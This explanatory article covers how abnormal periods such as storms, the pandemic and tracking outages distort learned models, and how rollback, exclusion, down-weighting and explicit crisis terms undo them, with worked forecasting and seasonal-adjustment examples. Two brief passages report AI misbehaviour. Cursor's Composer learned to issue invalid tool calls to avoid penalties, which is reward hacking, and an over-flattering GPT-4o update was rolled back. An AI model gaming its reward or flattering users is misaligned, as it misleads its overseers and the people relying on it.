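# Keeping or undoing what a model learned during abnormal periods

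## How an abnormal period gets into a model and how long it stays

A machine-learning model learns its behavior from data, and many models keep learning from new data after they are deployed. Some of that data comes from times when the world, or the system recording it, was not working normally, such as a pandemic, a tracking software failure, or the days after a product harmed someone. This data can change the model in ways that last after the abnormal period ends, and someone then has to decide whether to keep those changes.

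Suppose a shop uses a model to order bottled water and normally sells 100 cases a day. After a storm warning, people stock up, and the shop sells 300 cases a day for ten days. Sales then drop back to 100, but the model, which adjusts its forecast every night, still orders well over 200. The manager could wait for the forecast to come down, but would pay for unsold water in the meantime. Restoring last month's version of the model would be quicker, but it would be a mistake if some of the new customers stay. Here, *episode* means the ten days and the records and training that came from them.

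A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The simplest forecast has one, and a large language model has billions. Training compares the model's output with a recorded outcome, or scores it with a reward, and adjusts the parameters to bring later outputs closer to the outcome or raise the reward. The parameters keep the effect of this training even if the records are deleted, so the fitted model does not change when the manager removes the storm's sales figures from the database. Overriding Tuesday's order by hand does not correct Wednesday's either, because it changes only one output, and training has changed a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way across many inputs. A model whose parameters are frozen may forecast very badly during the storm, but the storm does not change it, so there is nothing to undo.

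### Three ways in

The shop's model updates continuously, so each day's sales move the forecast a little. *Spiking Neural Networks and Online Learning* (2019) classes such methods as passive, or "blind", because they update with all new data, whereas an active method waits until a detector finds a change. Blind updating does not include a check on whether the day was normal.

Language models can learn this way too. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model Composer from users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters, runs a set of tests and releases the result. A fault in the logging software at noon could therefore affect the model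 released that evening, unless the tests covered whatever the fault had distorted. According to Cursor, most other providers train on fixed data sets and release a new model every few months.

In scheduled retraining, the more familiar arrangement, the owner refits the model at set intervals on a window, meaning a fixed length of recent data. The episode enters the model at the first refit whose window includes it, and leaves as the window moves past it, whereas in a continuously updated forecast it fades slowly. Suppose the shop forecast each day's sales as the average of the last 30 days. After the storm, the forecast would be 167. It would stay there for 20 normal days, while all ten storm days were still in the window, and then fall to 100 over the next ten as they dropped out. If a model compared each week with the same week of the previous year, the storm would affect its forecasts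 again twelve months later.

In deliberate fine-tuning, the developer teaches the model a lesson by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports one such correction. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach its default model to recognize distress and guide people toward professional care, and it reported that this reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. The raw records of an abnormal period may play little part in such training, because the result depends on which examples the developer selects and what the developer judges a good answer would have been. The change stays in the parameters until somebody trains the model again or replaces it, even after conditions return to normal.

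### Five treatments

The simplest treatment is to keep what the model learned and let later data correct it, though that may not happen. A *rollback* restores the model from a *checkpoint*, a copy of its parameters saved before the episode. This also discards everything useful that the model learned after the copy was saved. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering.

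*Exclusion* means refitting the model without the episode's data. The Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy, called this "simple but crude" during the lockdowns of 2020. It leaves a gap in the data, which matters to any model that needs last year's figures, and the gap's boundaries are hard to set when countries reopen gradually and on different dates. Exclusion can also teach a model new behavior if the model's own actions determine which data are excluded. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model Composer had made an invalid request to a tool. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, those failures were no longer penalized. Cursor put the examples back and counted them as bad ones.

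*Down-weighting* keeps the episode's data but gives it less influence on the fit than ordinary data. An *explicit crisis term* is a part of the model that absorbs the episode's effect, so that the rest describes normal conditions. In the shop, it could simply be an extra input that is 1 on storm days and 0 on all others. Instead of discarding data, the Smith Institute preferred a similar approach, adding information to the historical record that describes the lockdown and the reopening.

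### When the relation itself has changed

Before choosing among these, the manager would want to know what changed. The storm might have brought in people from a flooded district, each buying as much water as such households always buy. A model that forecasts from the number and type of customers would still be right about every one of them, and only the mix of inputs would be new. Or the usual customers might have come and each bought three times the usual amount. The same inputs would then go with a different outcome. This is *concept drift*, a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts.

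Usage varies, and a reader who goes to the literature will meet a wider sense. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, apply the term to any change in the joint distribution of inputs X and outcome y. They split that distribution into two factors,

P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X),

where P(X) says how often each input occurs and P(y | X) says how likely each outcome is once the input is known. Either factor can move while the other stays put, and in practice they often move together. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, give the usual names: a change in P(y | X) is real drift and a change in P(X) is virtual drift. Concept drift in the narrow sense is real drift.

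In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) used artificial data streams to compare retraining after a change in the rule linking inputs to outcome with retraining after a change in the inputs alone. In two streams, the rule changed halfway through. A model that never adapted was 86.7 percent accurate on one and 60.4 percent on the other, and retraining after an alarm raised these figures to 91.7 and 86.2. In another stream, where only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels (recorded outcomes, which often cost money) and raised accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. The common kind of monitor, which tracks a model's error rate, does not distinguish between the two situations, and in Oda's tests such monitors also raised alarms on the stream where only the inputs changed. A rise in errors alone is therefore a poor reason to retrain.

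Oda's results apply only partly to episodes, because the new rule in these streams stayed in force to the end and no model had to unlearn it. They do suggest two practical limits on detecting a changed relation. First, late labels delay detection by the same amount. When labels arrived 1,000 samples late, detection moved from 1,300 samples after the change to 2,300. Second, when old and new inputs barely overlap, the data cannot show whether the relation has changed. Oda calls this case "incomparable" and recommends collecting more data. The first weeks of a lockdown may well have produced this case for many models.

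Even a real change in the relation may not require adaptation. *Spiking Neural Networks and Online Learning* warns that a brief "blip" can be mistaken for drift even though it has no bearing on future data. The hardest thing to find out is often whether an episode is a one-off shock or a lasting change, and a continuously updated model responds to both in the same way at first.

### How long the storm stays in the forecast

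Exponential smoothing, one of the oldest forecasting methods, makes it possible to follow an episode in and out of a model by hand. The model has one number, its current estimate of the level of sales. MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* gives the rule as

new estimate = α × today's value + (1 − α) × old estimate,

where α, the update weight, lies between 0 and 1. The new estimate serves as the forecast for the next day. With α = 0.1 the forecast closes a tenth of the gap between itself and what the shop actually sold. After one storm day it moves from 100 to 120, after two to 138, and after ten to 230. The same rule then works in reverse. Each normal day removes a tenth of the remaining excess, and it takes 31 of them to bring the estimate back within 5 cases of normal. Ten unusual days have distorted the orders for a month.

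| | Update weight 0.1 | Update weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after one storm day | 120 | 160 |
| Estimate after ten storm days | 230 | 294 |
| Shortfall in the forecast for the tenth storm day | 77 | 8 |
| Normal days until within 5 of 100 | 31 | 11 |

A faster model's estimate of normal demand becomes wrong sooner and recovers sooner, but the model forecasts demand much better during the storm. Over the ten days, the slow model falls short by about 1,300 cases in total and the fast one by about 650. Afterwards, each model orders too much by the same total as it had fallen short, because the upward and downward corrections to an estimate that starts and ends at 100 must add up to the same amount.

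These figures favor the fast model, but the slow model's estimate is steadier on ordinary days, when sales vary randomly around 100. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 20 and each day is independent of the last, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.6 at the low weight and 8.4 at the high one. Learning fast also gains little when an episode is very short. After a single day at 300, both models over-order by 200 cases in total, the fast one within about a week and the slow one in small amounts over several weeks. A business that mostly has one-day glitches in its records therefore has less reason to learn fast than one that has long disruptions.

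The same example, with α = 0.1 and the storm just over, illustrates the treatments. If the manager keeps what the model learned, the estimate starts at 230. Rolling back to the checkpoint from before the storm returns it to 100 at once. Excluding the storm days also gives 100, but the two results match only because a model with one parameter has learned nothing else that a rollback could lose. If the manager had cut the update weight to 0.02 for the storm days, the estimate would have reached 137 and needed 19 normal days to come within 5 of 100. A crisis term of 200 cases would have kept the underlying estimate at 100 and still produced forecasts of 300 during the storm, provided that someone knew which days to switch it on and how large to make it. These results assume that sales return to 100. If sales had stayed at 300, the model rolled back to 100 would have taken 36 days to come within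 5 of the new level, compared with 26 days for the model that kept what it had learned.

### The failures of 2020

In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic put a great many models through an abnormal period at the same time. The Smith Institute wrote that finely tuned models of demand in shops and in the energy sector had become "worthless", and it expected data scientists to be dealing with the polluted records for years. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reported on the effects among consumer businesses. Some of the clearer figures come from the grocery delivery company Instacart.

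Instacart's customers order through an app, and people the company calls shoppers collect the goods from stores. A model predicts whether a store will have a product on the shelf, and it learns from what shoppers mark as found or not found. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the model's measured accuracy began to fall in mid-March and dropped from 93 percent to 61 percent. Customers were emptying the shelves of toilet paper, wipes and eggs, so a product's record over the previous weeks was no longer a reliable guide to whether it would be in stock. This is concept drift, very probably combined with a change in the inputs, since people were also ordering different things.

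To help the model learn faster, the engineers trained it on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* reports a larger cut, from 30 days to one week and in some cases to three days, though the two accounts may describe different moments. By June the measure had recovered to about 85 percent, still below its earlier level. It is impossible to say how much of that recovery came from the shorter window. Vanian reports that the company also retuned the model's settings and began to recompute its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. The first wave of panic buying may also have eased by then.

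A short window can leave too little data on products that sell less often than the water in the example, which the shop sells every day. Most products in Instacart's catalog seldom sell in any one store, and ten days of records may contain nothing about them. Instacart later redesigned its system to combine three components that adapt at different speeds, instead of looking for one right speed. The slowest estimates how often shoppers typically find an item, using between 7 and 180 days of data, and for a rarely bought product it may draw on stores across the country. The second measures how far the last half day to 30 days depart from that baseline. The third uses the latest observation, which is recent enough to help for only about 1 percent of items. This design resembles a crisis term that is always on, so nobody has to declare a crisis, but a long enough disruption will still change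 the baseline.

Instacart also found a response that doesn't change the model's parameters. The app shows a product as available when its predicted probability passes a threshold. Retraining during a crisis is difficult because, as Instacart explains, a model needs ample observations before it adapts to an abrupt shift. In the meantime, engineers can raise the threshold, even for a single retailer, region or category. Customers then see fewer products but receive more of what they order. When the shelves fill up again, engineers can lower the threshold the same day, without a checkpoint or retraining.

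## Telling a one-off shock from a lasting change

The first step is to date the episode and decide whether the records were wrong while conditions stayed normal, conditions changed temporarily, or conditions changed for good. The model's owner can usually correct or exclude faulty records. After a temporary change, the episode's records are accurate but will mislead the model because they describe conditions that have ended. After a lasting change, the episode's records are the best guide to the future, and the older data is misleading.

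Dating an abnormal period is complicated because it can affect data for dates before it began. On March 26, 2020, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, warned in its *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* that figures for February might already be unreliable. Many national offices compile February's figures in March, and in 2020 they had to do so during lockdown, with limited resources and late or missing replies.

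Telling faulty records from a real change usually requires knowledge from outside the data. In the United States, employment at museums, zoos and parks rises every summer, and this rise seems to have abruptly become larger in the mid-2000s. The cause might be a change in reporting rather than in the industry, as the economist James Stock noted in a comment published with Jonathan Wright's *Unseasonal Seasonals?* (2013), and a graph of the series would look the same in either case.

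### Three shapes

Statisticians sort shocks into three types by what the series does next. An *additive outlier* affects a single observation. A *transitory change* fades at a steady rate. A *level shift* moves the series to a new level, where it stays. Suppose a monthly index stands at 100 and suddenly falls to 60. The next month, it would be back at 100 after an additive outlier, at 72 after a transitory change in which 70 percent of the gap remains each month, and still at 60 after a level shift.

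| Month | Additive outlier | Transitory change | Level shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shock | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 month later | 100 | 72 | 60 |
| 2 months later | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 months later | 100 | 86 | 60 |
| 6 months later | 100 | 95 | 60 |

Each shape can be added to the model as an extra input, an explicit crisis term. The input is 0 before the shock. Starting in the shock month, its values are 1, 0, 0 for an additive outlier; 1, 0.7, 0.49 for a transitory change; and 1, 1, 1 for a level shift. The model estimates only the size of the shock (here −40).

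The shape of an anomaly is not enough to identify its cause. A scanner that fails for a month and a strike that lasts a month both produce an additive outlier. A scanner that undercounts from March onward produces a level shift even though sales have not changed. The check on the records therefore has to come first.

Real series follow these shapes only loosely. *What's Going on with the Large Revisions in Seasonally Adjusted Employment Estimates?* (2022), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), explains how the agency labeled the collapse of April 2020 in two industries. BLS chose a transitory change for bars. Bars had 426,400 jobs in February 2020, 84,800 in April and 363,800 in December 2021, so 18 percent of the loss remained after 20 months. At the rate in the table, almost nothing would have remained. BLS chose a level shift for nursing homes, but they lost 44,000 jobs in April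 2020 and another 192,000 by the end of 2021, which is closer to a long decline. The labels could still serve their purpose of keeping the first collapse out of the estimated seasonal pattern.

### When the shock is the latest figure

In the month of the shock, all three columns of the table contain the same numbers. The three inputs are also identical, a row of zeros ending in a 1, so no statistical test can distinguish them. The next month's value will be near 100, 72 or 60. If the index ordinarily varies with a standard deviation of 10, a return to 100 is easy to recognize, but 72 and 60 differ by only 12, little more than one standard deviation. That difference grows to 20 in the second month and 26 in the third, so it may take three months to tell a slow recovery from no recovery.

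Eurostat advised statistical offices that, before the crisis figures came in, they should forecast them from earlier data, so that the gap between forecast and outcome would show the size of the shock. Once the figures arrived, the offices were to treat the crisis period as at least an additive outlier. With each new observation, they were to compare that label with a transitory change and a level shift, and switch if one of those fit better. An office that already expected an effect on the trend could start with a level shift, since an additive outlier assumes that the trend has not moved.

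Eurostat recommended choosing outliers using both statistical criteria and economic information, and it accepted automatic detection. It advised against assigning the shock to the seasonal pattern, because that would imply a similar outbreak at the same time every year. It thought the shock's full shape might turn out more complicated than any of the three. It also told offices to warn users that large revisions could continue for many quarters.

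A provisional label does little harm if the aim is only to protect the seasonal pattern. Each of the three inputs absorbs the latest figure completely, so the estimates from earlier data are the same whichever one the office picks. The choice matters more to a forecaster, because the forecast for the following month is 100, 72 or 60 depending on the label. Some mortality forecasters avoid an all-or-nothing choice by changing the weight on pandemic years as evidence arrives.

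### How a collapse becomes a season

Seasonal adjustment is a well-documented example of what can happen when a procedure does not distinguish a one-off shock from a lasting change. Employment, sales and many other series rise and fall at the same times each year. Statistical offices estimate this pattern and remove it so that readers can compare December with January. The corrections are large. Wright found that they alter the monthly change in US nonfarm payrolls, the most widely watched monthly count of jobs, by an average of 660,000.

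The standard program, X-12 (now X-13), estimates the usual January from a weighted average of neighboring Januaries. The most recent January has no later ones to include, so one version of the filter gives it a weight of 11/27, the previous January 11/27 and the one before that 5/27.

Suppose employment in January normally stands 100,000 below its trend, and that one year a banking crisis leaves it 400,000 below. The estimated seasonal effect becomes

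(11 × 400,000 + 11 × 100,000 + 5 × 100,000) / 27 ≈ 222,000.

The adjusted figure is therefore only 178,000 below trend, although the crisis eliminated 300,000 jobs. A year later employment is back to its usual 100,000 below trend, but the estimated seasonal effect is still 222,000, so the adjusted figure is 122,000 above trend. The following January this false strength falls to 56,000, and after that it is gone. Economists call this a seasonal echo. The program also makes the seasonal effects roughly cancel over the year, so false strength in winter comes with false weakness in other months.

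This arithmetic leaves out several steps of the real program, including one that automatically limits the influence of extreme values. But Wright points out that this step works on single months, and a recession lasts longer.

### The Great Recession in the payroll figures

The worst job losses of the 2007–09 recession had a financial cause but fell mostly in winter, between November 2008 and March 2009. To measure how this timing affected later adjusted figures, Wright approximately reproduced the official seasonal adjustment of 152 industry series. Wright ran it first on the real data, then with the figures for July 2008 to May 2009 altered so that adjusted employment fell steadily by about 550,000 jobs a month.

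If the timing of the losses had nothing to do with the season, the difference between the runs is the distortion. At first, the distortion raised reported payrolls by slightly more than 100,000 in the first half of the year and lowered them by about as much in the second half. It shrank each year and was small by 2013. A second method, which treated all of 2008 and 2009 as missing, gave a similar pattern and a distortion of about 100,000 in 2010.

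Errors of this size may have affected policy. In 2010, 2011 and 2012, the Federal Reserve began the year preparing to withdraw its unconventional support for the economy, then resumed that support when the apparent recovery faltered. Wright thinks misleading seasonal factors may have contributed. But they explain only part of the economy's strength in the spring of those years, and very little of it in the spring of 2013.

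BLS was not persuaded. Richard Tiller and Thomas Nardone of the agency replied in the same volume that nobody can observe a true seasonal factor, so there is nothing to measure a bias against. They also cited two BLS studies that found no serious distortion. One covered payrolls and treated the recession as a gradual decline that ran, on average, from October 2007 to May 2010. Wright objected that such a long decline leaves the winter concentration of job losses in the data. The objection is convincing, and it means that much of the disagreement is about when the episode began and ended. The other study covered the unemployment rate, for which Wright's own estimate of the distortion is also small, at most 0.08 percentage points.

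Nobody could have made Wright's correction in the winter of 2008–09, but it was possible from the second half of 2009, years before the echoes ended. The Federal Reserve Board made a similar correction to its industrial production figures in June 2010. BLS did not, which Wright considers understandable because payroll figures influence elections and manual changes could expose the agency to charges of political bias.

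### Slower seasonal factors and their cost

Wright's general remedy is to average over more years so that the seasonal factors change more slowly, which requires no judgment about particular episodes. Of the 152 series, 118 used a filter that places 87 percent of its weight on five years, and 31 used an even shorter one. The next table continues the invented example by comparing the fast filter with a slow one that gives equal weight to the last ten Januaries. The fall to 400,000 below trend happens once in the first pair of columns, and recurs every January after that in the second.

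| Adjusted January figure, thousands from trend | One-off shock, fast filter | One-off shock, slow filter | New seasonal pattern, fast filter | New seasonal pattern, slow filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | −178 | −270 | −178 | −270 |
| 1 year later | +122 | +30 | −56 | −240 |
| 2 years later | +56 | +30 | 0 | −210 |
| 3 years later | 0 | +30 | 0 | −180 |
| 9 years later | 0 | +30 | 0 | 0 |

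The correct figures would be −300 and then zero for the one-off shock, and zero throughout for the new pattern. In the first year, each filter gives the same answer in both situations. The slow filter does much better if the shock was a one-off, although its small error lasts for nine more years. If January has really changed, the slow filter's figures show a false winter slump for most of a decade.

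Courier employment is a real example of that drawback. As people moved their Christmas shopping online, delivery companies began to hire more workers each December. Even the existing filters adapted slowly, so seasonally adjusted employment still jumped every December and fell back in the new year, and a slower filter would have made this worse.

To find out which error matters more in practice, Wright tested how well a simple model using adjusted payrolls could forecast later unadjusted ones. Giving equal weight to all years reduced the typical forecast error from 0.77 to 0.72 percent at six months and from 1.73 to 1.66 percent at twelve, with no gain at one month. When Wright used a richer model with industry detail, most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Slower filters also mostly did slightly better on six other economic series with data back to 1960.

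Stock tested the same 152 series and rejected constant seasonal patterns in 48 percent of them, including every series in leisure and hospitality. But Stock estimated that the typical drift over ten years was small, which supports Wright's proposal. Tiller and Nardone agreed that longer filters had advantages but said they hardly reduced the recession's distortion. Wright's estimate is more favorable, with a slower filter moving payrolls by roughly 50,000 in the opposite direction to the distortion, although the 100,000 figure came from a separate experiment. Slower factors are a reasonable default for series with stable seasonal patterns, but an analyst who knows the dates of a shock can do better by labeling it.

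### Did the echoes return after COVID-19?

The job losses of spring 2020 were so large that BLS intervened by hand. *Reasonable Seasonals?* (Lucca and Wright, 2021), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, reports that in April 2020 about 90 percent of employment was in sectors that BLS had marked as additive outliers. The agency then removed the marks slowly, and in February 2021 they still covered most employment.

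Lucca and Wright expected a smaller echo from the months and sectors that were not marked. They repeated the official adjustment with every sector marked from March 2020 onward and compared the results with the official ones. From the difference, they forecast that BLS would overstate payroll growth by about 90,000 jobs a month in March and April 2021, continue to overstate it somewhat until late summer, and then understate it.

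The revisions that BLS published in February 2022 followed this pattern. Patrick and Polite report in *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2021 Benchmarks* that the agency lowered its 2021 job growth figures by 81,000 for March, 6,000 for April, 167,000 for May, 405,000 for June and 402,000 for July. It raised the figures for every month from August to December, including by 398,000 for November and 311,000 for December.

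The forecast was right about the direction but not the size, since the largest revisions were several times bigger than 90,000. The revisions are also an imperfect test because BLS had updated its employment counts and its estimates for new and closing businesses at the same time, and the November and December figures included late survey replies. BLS attributed the unusual size of the revisions to its seasonal adjustment, in which it had begun to use transitory changes and level shifts as well as additive outliers. Some of the difference may also reflect new seasonal patterns BLS had detected. An echo very probably appeared in the payroll figures, but its exact size is unknown.

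Claims for unemployment benefits give cleaner evidence. In one week of March 2020, more than 6 million Americans filed claims, compared with about 200,000 in a normal week. Axios' *Jobless claims aren't as low as they seemed* (2023) reports that this surge distorted the seasonal adjustment three years later. In April 2023 the Labor Department changed its method, and Fortune (2023) reports that the figures for the two previous weeks rose by nearly 50,000 each, to 246,000 and 247,000. Until then, the adjusted figures had been too low around the time of year when the original shock hit, which made the labor market look healthier than it was.

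Marking every month as an outlier would prevent such echoes, but it would also delay the recognition of new seasonal patterns, as Lucca and Wright acknowledge. New York City's budget office (NYC OMB) accepted that delay and marked the job losses of spring 2020 and every month of the unusually fast recovery as outliers. By 2023, monthly job growth in the city had begun to return to its earlier pattern. Evidence of this kind can justify declaring an episode over.

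### Tests of outlier treatment

In the largest comparison, a review of its 2021 data, BLS found that no single treatment of outliers suited every series, even within one survey and one crisis. *The challenges of seasonal adjustment for the Current Employment Statistics survey* reports that the agency fitted two models to each of 4,918 real series, one with only additive outliers and one with all the outlier types. It compared them on a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra terms. The model with all the types scored better in 68 percent of the series that count all employees, but in only about a third of those for hours and earnings, where the pandemic had less effect.

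The same review found that a shock can also distort the estimates for earlier years. When the model used only additive outliers, the collapse of March 2020 weakened the estimated seasonal rise for March in preceding years. In the 2020 review, BLS had dealt with this by running the program twice, taking the figures up to February 2020 from a run without pandemic data and the later figures from a run on all the data.

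The choice of program also matters. *COVID-19 and Seasonal Adjustment* (Abeln and Jacobs, 2022) compares three methods on Dutch economic output and US benefit claims. X-13 and a newer method, CAMPLET, absorbed part of the crisis into the seasonal pattern unless the analyst marked it as an outlier. The third method, STL, did not require this step because it automatically gives extreme values less weight. This is weak evidence for preferring STL in general, since each method was tried on only one or two series.

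A good fit on real data does not prove that a label is correct, because nobody observes the true seasonal pattern. Abeln and Jacobs therefore call for simulations in which the researcher builds the series and knows its components. Wright ran a similar test before the pandemic by adding 1 percent to employment in the first three months of 2007. Adjusted employment rose by only about 0.8 percent, because the program treated the rest as seasonal. The following January, adjusted employment was about 0.15 percent too low, and the effect had mostly disappeared after three years.

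Automatic detection can also miss mild shocks that still change the estimated seasonal pattern. *Implications of not controlling for known events in seasonal adjustment* (Hungnes, Skjerpen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case in Norway. Stricter rules on sales reports reduced the supply of homes in early 2022, and looser lending rules let more people borrow from the start of 2023. Both changes probably pushed up home prices at a time of year when they normally rise. The seasonal adjustment program treated the larger rises as a stronger seasonal pattern and, because the pattern seemed to be changing, selected a very short filter.

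The published index fell by 0.9 percent between May and November 2023. The fall was 3.6 percent when Hungnes and colleagues treated every month of 2022 and 2023 as an outlier. In December 2023, Norway's central bank raised its interest rate and said that house prices had "increased a little in recent months", though it might have raised the rate anyway. Automatic outlier detection flagged three months, none of them a January, and left the adjusted index almost unchanged. An analyst who knew when the two rules took effect could have marked both winters as outliers without automatic detection.

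## Removing the effects of outages and faulty records

Undoing what a model learned is easiest to justify when the records were wrong but the world was normal, because there is no new pattern to preserve. It is difficult to find all the records that the fault affected without discarding too many others. Google's procedure for automated advertising excludes the affected records, while the software company Elastic rolls its anomaly detector back to an earlier state.

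### A tracking failure of three days

Google Ads sells advertising by auction, and an advertiser can leave the bidding to an automated system called Smart Bidding. A tag, a small piece of code on the advertiser's website, reports each conversion, meaning a sale or another action the advertiser wants. Smart Bidding uses conversion rates to help calculate its bid in each auction (Shah, 2021, *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding*). If a broken tag fails to report sales, the system can lower its bids even though sales have not changed.

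Suppose a shop gets 1,000 clicks a day on its ads and 50 of them lead to a sale: 25 on the day of the click, 15 the next day and 10 the day after that. The shop is willing to spend $20 on advertising per sale, so at a conversion rate of 5 percent it can bid $1 for a click. The tag then fails on days 11, 12 and 13, so Google receives no record of the sales made on those days.

| Day of click | Actual sales | Recorded sales | Missing sales |
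|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or earlier | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 9 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 11 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 12 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 13 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 14 or later | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The errors begin with clicks from day 9, two days before the fault, because some people who clicked that day bought on day 11, when the tag was failing to record sales. Clicks after day 13 are unaffected because the tag was working again by then.

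Smart Bidding's real calculation is more complicated, but this example assumes it takes a simple average over the clicks from days 2 to 15, once all their sales have come in. The next table shows the result for several choices of excluded dates.

| Days excluded | Clicks left | Recorded sales left | Inferred conversion rate | Bid per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 | 550 | 3.93% | $0.79 |
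| 11 to 13 | 11,000 | 515 | 4.68% | $0.94 |
| 10 to 13 | 10,000 | 490 | 4.90% | $0.98 |
| 9 to 13 | 9,000 | 450 | 5.00% | $1.00 |
| 11 to 15 | 9,000 | 415 | 4.61% | $0.92 |

Excluding only the three days of the fault leaves about 30 percent of the error. In the last row, the shop allowed for the delay but extended the range in the wrong direction, so it threw away two good days and kept both damaged ones. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that, in general, any corrupted data developers fail to identify can go on harming the model.

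It can be hard to tell when a fault began. In *Google Ads bug hits GCLID conversion tracking*, Adegbola describes a September 2024 fault in which Google Ads marked uploads of sales data as successful but showed no conversions. One advertiser with more than 250 affected accounts traced the start to 2 p.m. on September 12. Comparing Google's counts with the business's own order records is probably the surest way to find such a date. Faults can also be partial. In December 2025, an advertiser quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Offline Conversion Uploads Bug Being Worked On* (2025) reported that about 80 percent of uploaded conversions were missing, automated bidding was malfunctioning and clicks had dropped significantly.

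### Excluding the clicks

To create an exclusion, the advertiser enters a start and end time and chooses the campaigns and devices it covers. The dates refer to clicks, not sales, so the range has to start earlier than the fault by the usual delay between click and sale. Google's *About data exclusions* gives the example of an upload problem from October 15 to 18 with a five-day delay, where the advertiser should exclude October 10 to 18. Google recommends covering at least 90 percent of the clicks with affected conversions. In the shop's case, days 10 to 13 account for 140 of the 150 missing sales, or 93 percent.

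According to Google's *Shopping campaign performance fluctuations*, excluding dates changes only the predicted conversion rate and leaves the rest of the bidding history unchanged, so the system keeps some of what it learned on those dates.

Bidding should begin to settle a few days after an advertiser excludes past dates. If the fault affected a week or more of clicks, bidding may fluctuate for one or two conversion cycles (a cycle is the usual time from click to sale). For planned maintenance, the advertiser can set the exclusion in advance, and it usually takes effect within a day.

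Bids may stay too low while the system adjusts, and Google suggests accepting a lower return on advertising in the meantime. The shop could raise its limit from $20 to $25.45 a sale, which would bring the bid back to $1 at the inferred rate of 3.93 percent. Once the exclusion takes effect and the rate returns to 5 percent, the bid would rise to $1.27, so the shop would have to lower the limit to $20 again promptly to avoid overspending.

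Google also advises against removing an exclusion later, even to correct the records, because removal can cause new fluctuations. It does not explain how, but one likely reason is that the damaged days would count again. In the example, the inferred rate would then fall back toward 3.93 percent unless the shop had supplied every missing sale. Removing the exclusion also has little benefit, because excluded conversions still appear in Google's reports, and an advertiser who needs complete reports can wait at least five days and then upload the missing sales with the exclusion still in place.

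### Promotions are not faults

A three-day sale can distort a conversion rate as much as a broken tracking tag, but the purchases made during the sale are real. In an earlier version of its guidance, Google limited data exclusions to tracking problems and did not recommend them for irregular periods such as promotions. Its current guidance recommends them for outages in conversion data.

For promotions, Google offers a seasonality adjustment, in which the advertiser enters the expected change in conversion rate and its dates in advance. Google's *About seasonality adjustments* gives the example of a 50 percent increase during a three-day sale, after which bidding returns to its earlier behavior without a second correction. The adjustment is an explicit crisis term, and the advertiser has to guess its size. Google recommends it only for major changes because Smart Bidding already handles ordinary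 seasonal events. It works best for one to seven days and may work less well beyond 14. During the pandemic, Search Engine Land advised advertisers not to use it for the long changes they were then seeing.

In June 2026 Google added a trial version of promotion mode, which lasts 3 to 14 days. PPC Land (2026) explains that this mode raises the campaign's budget and allows a lower return, whereas a seasonality adjustment changes the conversion rate the system expects.

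Evidence from the Chinese retailer Alibaba suggests that a business could lose a lot by treating promotions as faults. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao held 33 promotions in 2022, which took up about half the year. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* that during one of them, the usual model predicted only a third of the actual conversion rate. They fine-tuned the model on the most similar days from earlier promotions, keeping the added parameters separate so that the main model would change less. They could not have done this if Alibaba had excluded past promotions and deleted the records. Alibaba reported that the method raised its conversion rate by 16 percent during its largest sale of 2022.

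### Why an anomaly detector becomes less sensitive

Elastic's software stores and searches data such as server logs. Its anomaly detector learns the normal range of a measure, such as a website's hourly number of requests, and gives a high score to values outside that range. The detector updates continuously, so an unusual day can change the range.

When values suddenly jump, the detector cannot immediately determine whether they will return to normal. Statistical offices faced the same problem with the latest figure in a series. Elastic handles this partly by giving less weight to values that are less likely under the current model, so that the model learns less from them. But a detector that ignored every unlikely value would never adapt to a lasting change. The detector therefore has to allow for both a temporary jump and a lasting one, which increases the variance of its predictions.

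A simplified calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose requests normally average 1,000 an hour with a standard deviation of 50, and then jump to 2,000. If the model gives a 10 percent probability to the new level and 90 percent to the old one, its average prediction is 1,100 and its variance is

0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000² + 50² = 92,500,

which is a standard deviation of about 304. Before the jump, a fall to 800 requests would have been four standard deviations below average and an obvious anomaly. Now it is only one standard deviation below, and the detector may miss it.

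With enough evidence, the detector can determine without help whether a change is lasting. In one of Elastic's examples, a code change caused a lasting increase in "page not found" errors. The detector started to model the new values separately after about six hours and switched to the new level roughly six hours later. When an operator knows that an event was a one-off, they can avoid this period of uncertainty by restoring the old model.

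### Restoring a snapshot

By default, the detector saves a snapshot, Elastic's name for a checkpoint, every three to four hours. According to Elastic's *Run a job*, the software keeps only one snapshot a day after the first day and deletes any that are more than ten days older than the newest. An operator who discovers a fault after two weeks may have no clean snapshot left. Operators can prevent this by marking a good snapshot for retention as soon as trouble appears.

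To restore the model, the operator reverts to the last snapshot from before the event. An operator who uses the programming interface must first close the job, which stops the detector from receiving and analyzing data.

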